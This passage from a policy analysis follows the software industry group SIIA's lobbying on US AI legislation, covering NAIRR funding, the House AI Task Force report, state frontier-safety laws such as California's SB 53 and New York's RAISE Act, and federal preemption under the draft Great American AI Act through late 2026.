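The full House did not act quickly after the unanimous committee vote. In September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* still showed that vote as the latest step. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly act on before the November elections concerned electricity costs. The CREATE AI Act does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse again.

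A search found no SIIA letter or statement devoted to either new bill. The House Science Committee's page, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists three endorsers: ITI, SeedAI and IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers. Heinrich's office named ITI and BSA among the Senate bill's supporters. SIIA is on neither list. TechNet endorsed the CREATE AI Act by name in 2026. Like SIIA in 2024, it presented startups as beneficiaries without mentioning the federal funding condition.

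SIIA still supports making the NAIRR permanent. It praised a broader proposal for doing so, the June 2026 discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026) from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Including the NAIRR in a large AI package might give it a better chance of reaching a vote, but would also tie a program with little visible opposition to more disputed subjects.

### Cost, scale and suppliers

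The task force's $2.6 billion figure is the obvious difficulty. CRA, which had signed the September 2024 coalition letter, warned after the 2025 reintroduction that the bill faced "new challenges within the current political climate", particularly from the Trump administration. Supporters reply that the present arrangement also does harm. IEEE-USA (2026) argued in a letter to the House committee that expensive computing and scarce data were holding back smaller companies and public colleges. That is a good reason to fund the NAIRR, but a weaker defense of a bill that contains no funding. Supporters who say the bill is cheap have to admit that the NAIRR might then be small.

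Even with the full amount, $430 million a year, the NAIRR could not match the spending of a single company like Google or Meta. The sponsors' fact sheet, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, said such companies were investing tens of billions of dollars a year. Booker nonetheless said in the announcement from Heinrich's office that the NAIRR would ensure AI research "isn't shaped only by a small number of large companies".

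That aim does not require matching Google's budget. A laboratory can learn why a model makes certain errors without training the largest model, and students can learn on smaller ones. The objection is much stronger if the aim is for universities or startups to build rivals to the leading models. SIIA came close to promising this in its February letter when it discussed the cost of building models outside the largest firms.

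The remaining concern is that the NAIRR would buy or borrow computing power from some of the large technology companies, so Kak and West's objection to the roadmap's spending applies here too. The bill expressly includes commercial cloud services, and the pilot's partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company that donates computing time may also gain future customers, since researchers tend to keep using the tools they know. SIIA's letters did not discuss these concerns, although Google, which SIIA had named as a member in 2023, sells cloud computing.

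Representative Valerie Foushee's interoperability amendment, which the House Science Committee adopted in June 2026, could make researchers less dependent on a single supplier by helping them move their work between systems. The NAIRR could also use computers at universities and government laboratories. But neither measure would stop a large part of any new appropriation from going to the big cloud companies and the firms that make their chips.

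## The House Task Force report and SIIA's case for one federal framework

In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a House task force on AI with twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats. They chose Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to lead it. SIIA commended the task force and the Senate working group in an October 2024 letter to congressional leaders, before the task force had issued its report.

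### What the Task Force recommended

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024) published its report on 17 December. The 253-page report has 15 chapters, on subjects including privacy, civil rights, intellectual property, health care, farming and energy. It contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations by its own count, which Iyer and Hendrix (2024) quote in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, though some accounts put the number of recommendations at 85.

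One of the Task Force's guiding principles was that regulation should stay with the agencies that already supervise each sector, so bank regulators would handle AI in lending and the FDA would handle AI in medical devices. This is very close to SIIA's 2023 Blueprint, which also left the rules for high-risk systems to sector agencies. Another principle was that Congress should proceed incrementally, passing laws on particular problems as it came to understand them instead of attempting one comprehensive AI act.

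In a statement attributed to Paul Lekas, SIIA praised the report, particularly its material on education and the workforce. It endorsed the sector-specific approach and said that incremental lawmaking would give Congress the flexibility to keep up with the technology. It also thanked the Task Force for recognizing "the need for a consolidated federal framework" and warned that "a patchwork of 50 different AI regulations" would undermine American leadership.

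On preemption, the Task Force had gone only as far as recommending a study of the federal and state rules that already apply to AI across sectors. Its chapter on the subject describes preemption as a tool Congress could use for various purposes. The members found that it raises complex legal and policy questions, and that Congress would need precise definitions to displace only the state laws it meant to.

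So SIIA credited the Task Force with a conclusion it had not reached. The 24 members from both parties who signed the report had agreed only on a study. SIIA may still have judged the politics correctly, since Obernolte went on to draft a preemption bill.

The two things SIIA praised are also in some tension. If Congress legislates one problem at a time, most subjects will have no new federal rule for years. In the meantime, either states can keep regulating those subjects and the patchwork continues, or Congress stops them before it has written replacements for their laws. SIIA did not say in its statement which it preferred.

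### Floors, ceilings and single subjects

Preemption comes in several forms. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, will require developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, under amendments described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's SB 53, a similar law from 2025, generally allows 15 days. If Congress set a seven-day deadline, the form of preemption it chose would determine whether New York and California could keep theirs.

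If the federal deadline were a minimum standard, or floor, every developer would have to report within seven days. California's 15-day deadline would no longer be enough, but New York could keep its 72-hour deadline because a floor allows states to set stricter rules.

If Congress also made seven days the ceiling, New York could not require a shorter deadline, and developers would have a single deadline nationwide.

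Congress could instead forbid all state laws on incident reporting, even those consistent with federal law. States could still legislate on other matters, such as what developers must disclose about their training data.

SIIA wants a single federal framework, which a federal floor would not provide because up to 50 states could still add their own rules. The 2023 Blueprint states that federal law "must preempt state law on AI oversight", and SIIA asked for a consolidated framework in its December 2024 statement. Both positions require either a federal ceiling on state rules or a bar on states regulating whole subjects.

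### Two state bills SIIA rejected

SIIA had been making the same case against particular state bills. The best known was California's SB 1047, which the legislature considered in the summer of 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued if a developer's failure led to catastrophic harm.

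In an August statement, SIIA acknowledged that a committee had improved the bill but asked legislators to "hit pause". It objected partly because of the burdens on innovators and partly because it believed oversight "should be coordinated at the federal level". It said lawmakers should focus on giving resources to NIST's AI Safety Institute.

The argument about consistency has some force, because California's rules would have affected nearly every leading American developer, wherever its customers were. But the proposed alternative was much weaker than the enforceable duties California was considering, because the institute could not make binding rules.

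Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He shared one of SIIA's objections, that the bill covered models based on their size and cost and ignored how risky their use was. But he did not accept that the state should wait for the federal government, and wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. A year later he signed SB 53.

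SIIA also opposed New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on substantial amendments. Besides the 72-hour rule, the amendments require developers to publish a framework describing how they handle risk, with standardized criteria. By the end of 2025, the two states where SIIA had fought hardest both had frontier safety laws, though California's was milder than the bill SIIA had first opposed.

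### From a moratorium to a federal offer

In 2025 House Republicans tried to preempt state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place. Their provision in a budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and systems for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

SIIA published a four-part Federal AI Legislative Roadmap on 9 December 2025, five months after that vote. Its proposals included federal duties for developers of foundation models, a considerable change from the Blueprint, which had opposed regulating general-purpose systems during development. SIIA wrote to the House Science Committee in January 2026.

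The most likely explanation is that calling for preemption alone was no longer plausible. After a 99 to 1 vote, anyone who wanted Congress to displace state law had to say what would replace it. SB 53 had also already imposed duties on large developers in California, so a federal version would burden them less than it would have in 2023 and might spare them a different version in every other state.

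Two days after the roadmap, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and directed White House officials to prepare recommendations for legislation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has contested every federal preemption move since that month, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot do so alone. Agency regulations can override state law where Congress has authorized it, but Congress has passed no general AI statute that would give agencies that authority.

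### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of such a statute on 4 June 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, meaning that the sponsors wanted comments before introducing a bill. SIIA praised the draft that month.

The main duties would fall on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to publish a framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and deployment decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. They would also have to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and notify CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, of accidents. The draft protects whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million a day, according to the Future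 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In return, states would lose some of their power over AI models for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that laws on the use or deployment of models would be exempt. The sponsors' questions and answers, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), divide the affected state laws into those the act would "federalize" and those it would preempt. Only the "federalized" laws would have a federal counterpart for a state's residents to rely on afterwards. Roll Call pointed out that the draft makes no such distinction.

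| State law | What it covers | Under the June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers at frontier developers | Federal duties replace them; state attorneys general could enforce these |
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Preempted |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks and similar marks on AI-generated content | Preempted in part |
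| Laws on use or deployment, such as rules for employers that use hiring software | How organizations use AI on people | Left in place |

The last row matters a good deal to SIIA because many of its members sell AI tools to schools, banks and employers and do not train frontier models. A company with an essay-scoring system could still face one set of rules in Texas and another in Illinois, because those rules would concern the system's use. The draft would consolidate the law for the largest developers but leave in place much of the patchwork of state rules that SIIA complained about in December 2024.

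AB 2013 divides SIIA's members in another way. The draft suits developers on this point and is consistent with SIIA's 2023 copyright filing, which opposed any special duty under copyright law to disclose training data. A publisher trying to learn whether someone had trained on its journals would lose a possible source of information. Trahan's office objected that the California law has no size threshold and so also covers small developers, but that supports adding a threshold at least as much as abolishing the duty.

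### Would preemption leave a gap?

Before the draft existed, state officials and advocacy groups had already made their main objection, that Congress should not take away states' power to regulate AI while offering the public little or no protection of its own. An article on the New York State Senate's site, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* (2025), made this case against the ten-year moratorium, saying that Congress had "done almost nothing" about voters' concerns over bias, surveillance and impersonation. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights organizations, discussed the threat to state safeguards in its *Leadership Conference Letter for the Record Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on AI* (2025), addressed to a House subcommittee that September.

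The New York article also suggested that the moratorium violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. That argument is harder to win because Congress can generally override state rules on interstate commerce. But in *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that a valid preemption law must regulate private parties and cannot just give orders to state legislatures. Lawyers could have argued over whether the moratorium regulated private parties or gave orders to states. A statute that imposes a duty on developers and displaces state versions of that duty is much easier to defend.

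SIIA answers the objection about a gap by saying that it wants federal rules as well as preemption. This was true on paper even in 2023, when the Blueprint called for a law on high-risk systems. But the bills SIIA pressed Congress to pass in 2024 put almost no duties on AI companies, while in its statement on SB 1047 it asked California to stand aside immediately, so the critics had the stronger argument then. SIIA's reply is more credible now because the 2025 roadmap and the Obernolte draft, which it supports, both include obligations for developers.

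Whether the reply succeeds depends on how closely the federal duties match the state powers they displace. They match fairly well on frontier safety. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft closely tracks the California, New York and Illinois measures, though it defines a critical safety incident differently and sets a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". California puts some duties on developers of frontier models regardless of revenue, so under the draft a young company with a frontier model and little revenue could escape rules that now apply to it.

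The same finding weakens the case for urgency. If three large states have written similar laws, a developer can satisfy most of their requirements with one set of documents, a lighter burden than the 50 different regimes SIIA describes. The remaining differences in deadlines and definitions still cost money and could multiply as more states legislate. A federal law could fix those differences while leaving states free to address new dangers in model development that Congress had not foreseen.

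Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made the most useful assessment, because he wanted a federal law but still objected to this one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its sweeping preemption. He proposed fixing the bill. Narrowing the preemption to subjects on which the draft creates a federal duty would answer much of the objection about a gap, but it would give SIIA less uniformity than it has asked for.

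Some on the right also opposed preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, told reporters in June that it was a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported. This makes it hard to find enough votes, because supporters have to add federal duties to win Democrats without losing Republicans who dislike taking power from the states.

### Where the matter stood in late 2026

Part of the draft soon became a separate bill. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July with sponsors from both parties, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The Great American AI Act does not appear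 to have become law by early December.

A search for SIIA statements from the autumn found nothing on the federal bills and one item on New York City, CCIA's *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*, published on 5 October 2026. A federal law limited to model development might have little effect on city rules about how businesses use AI.

By then, CCIA was the more visible advocate for a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (29 November 2026) said technology companies had lost the fight over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, and that Congress was now weighing a floor. A true floor would let New York keep its 72-hour deadline and let other states set stricter ones.
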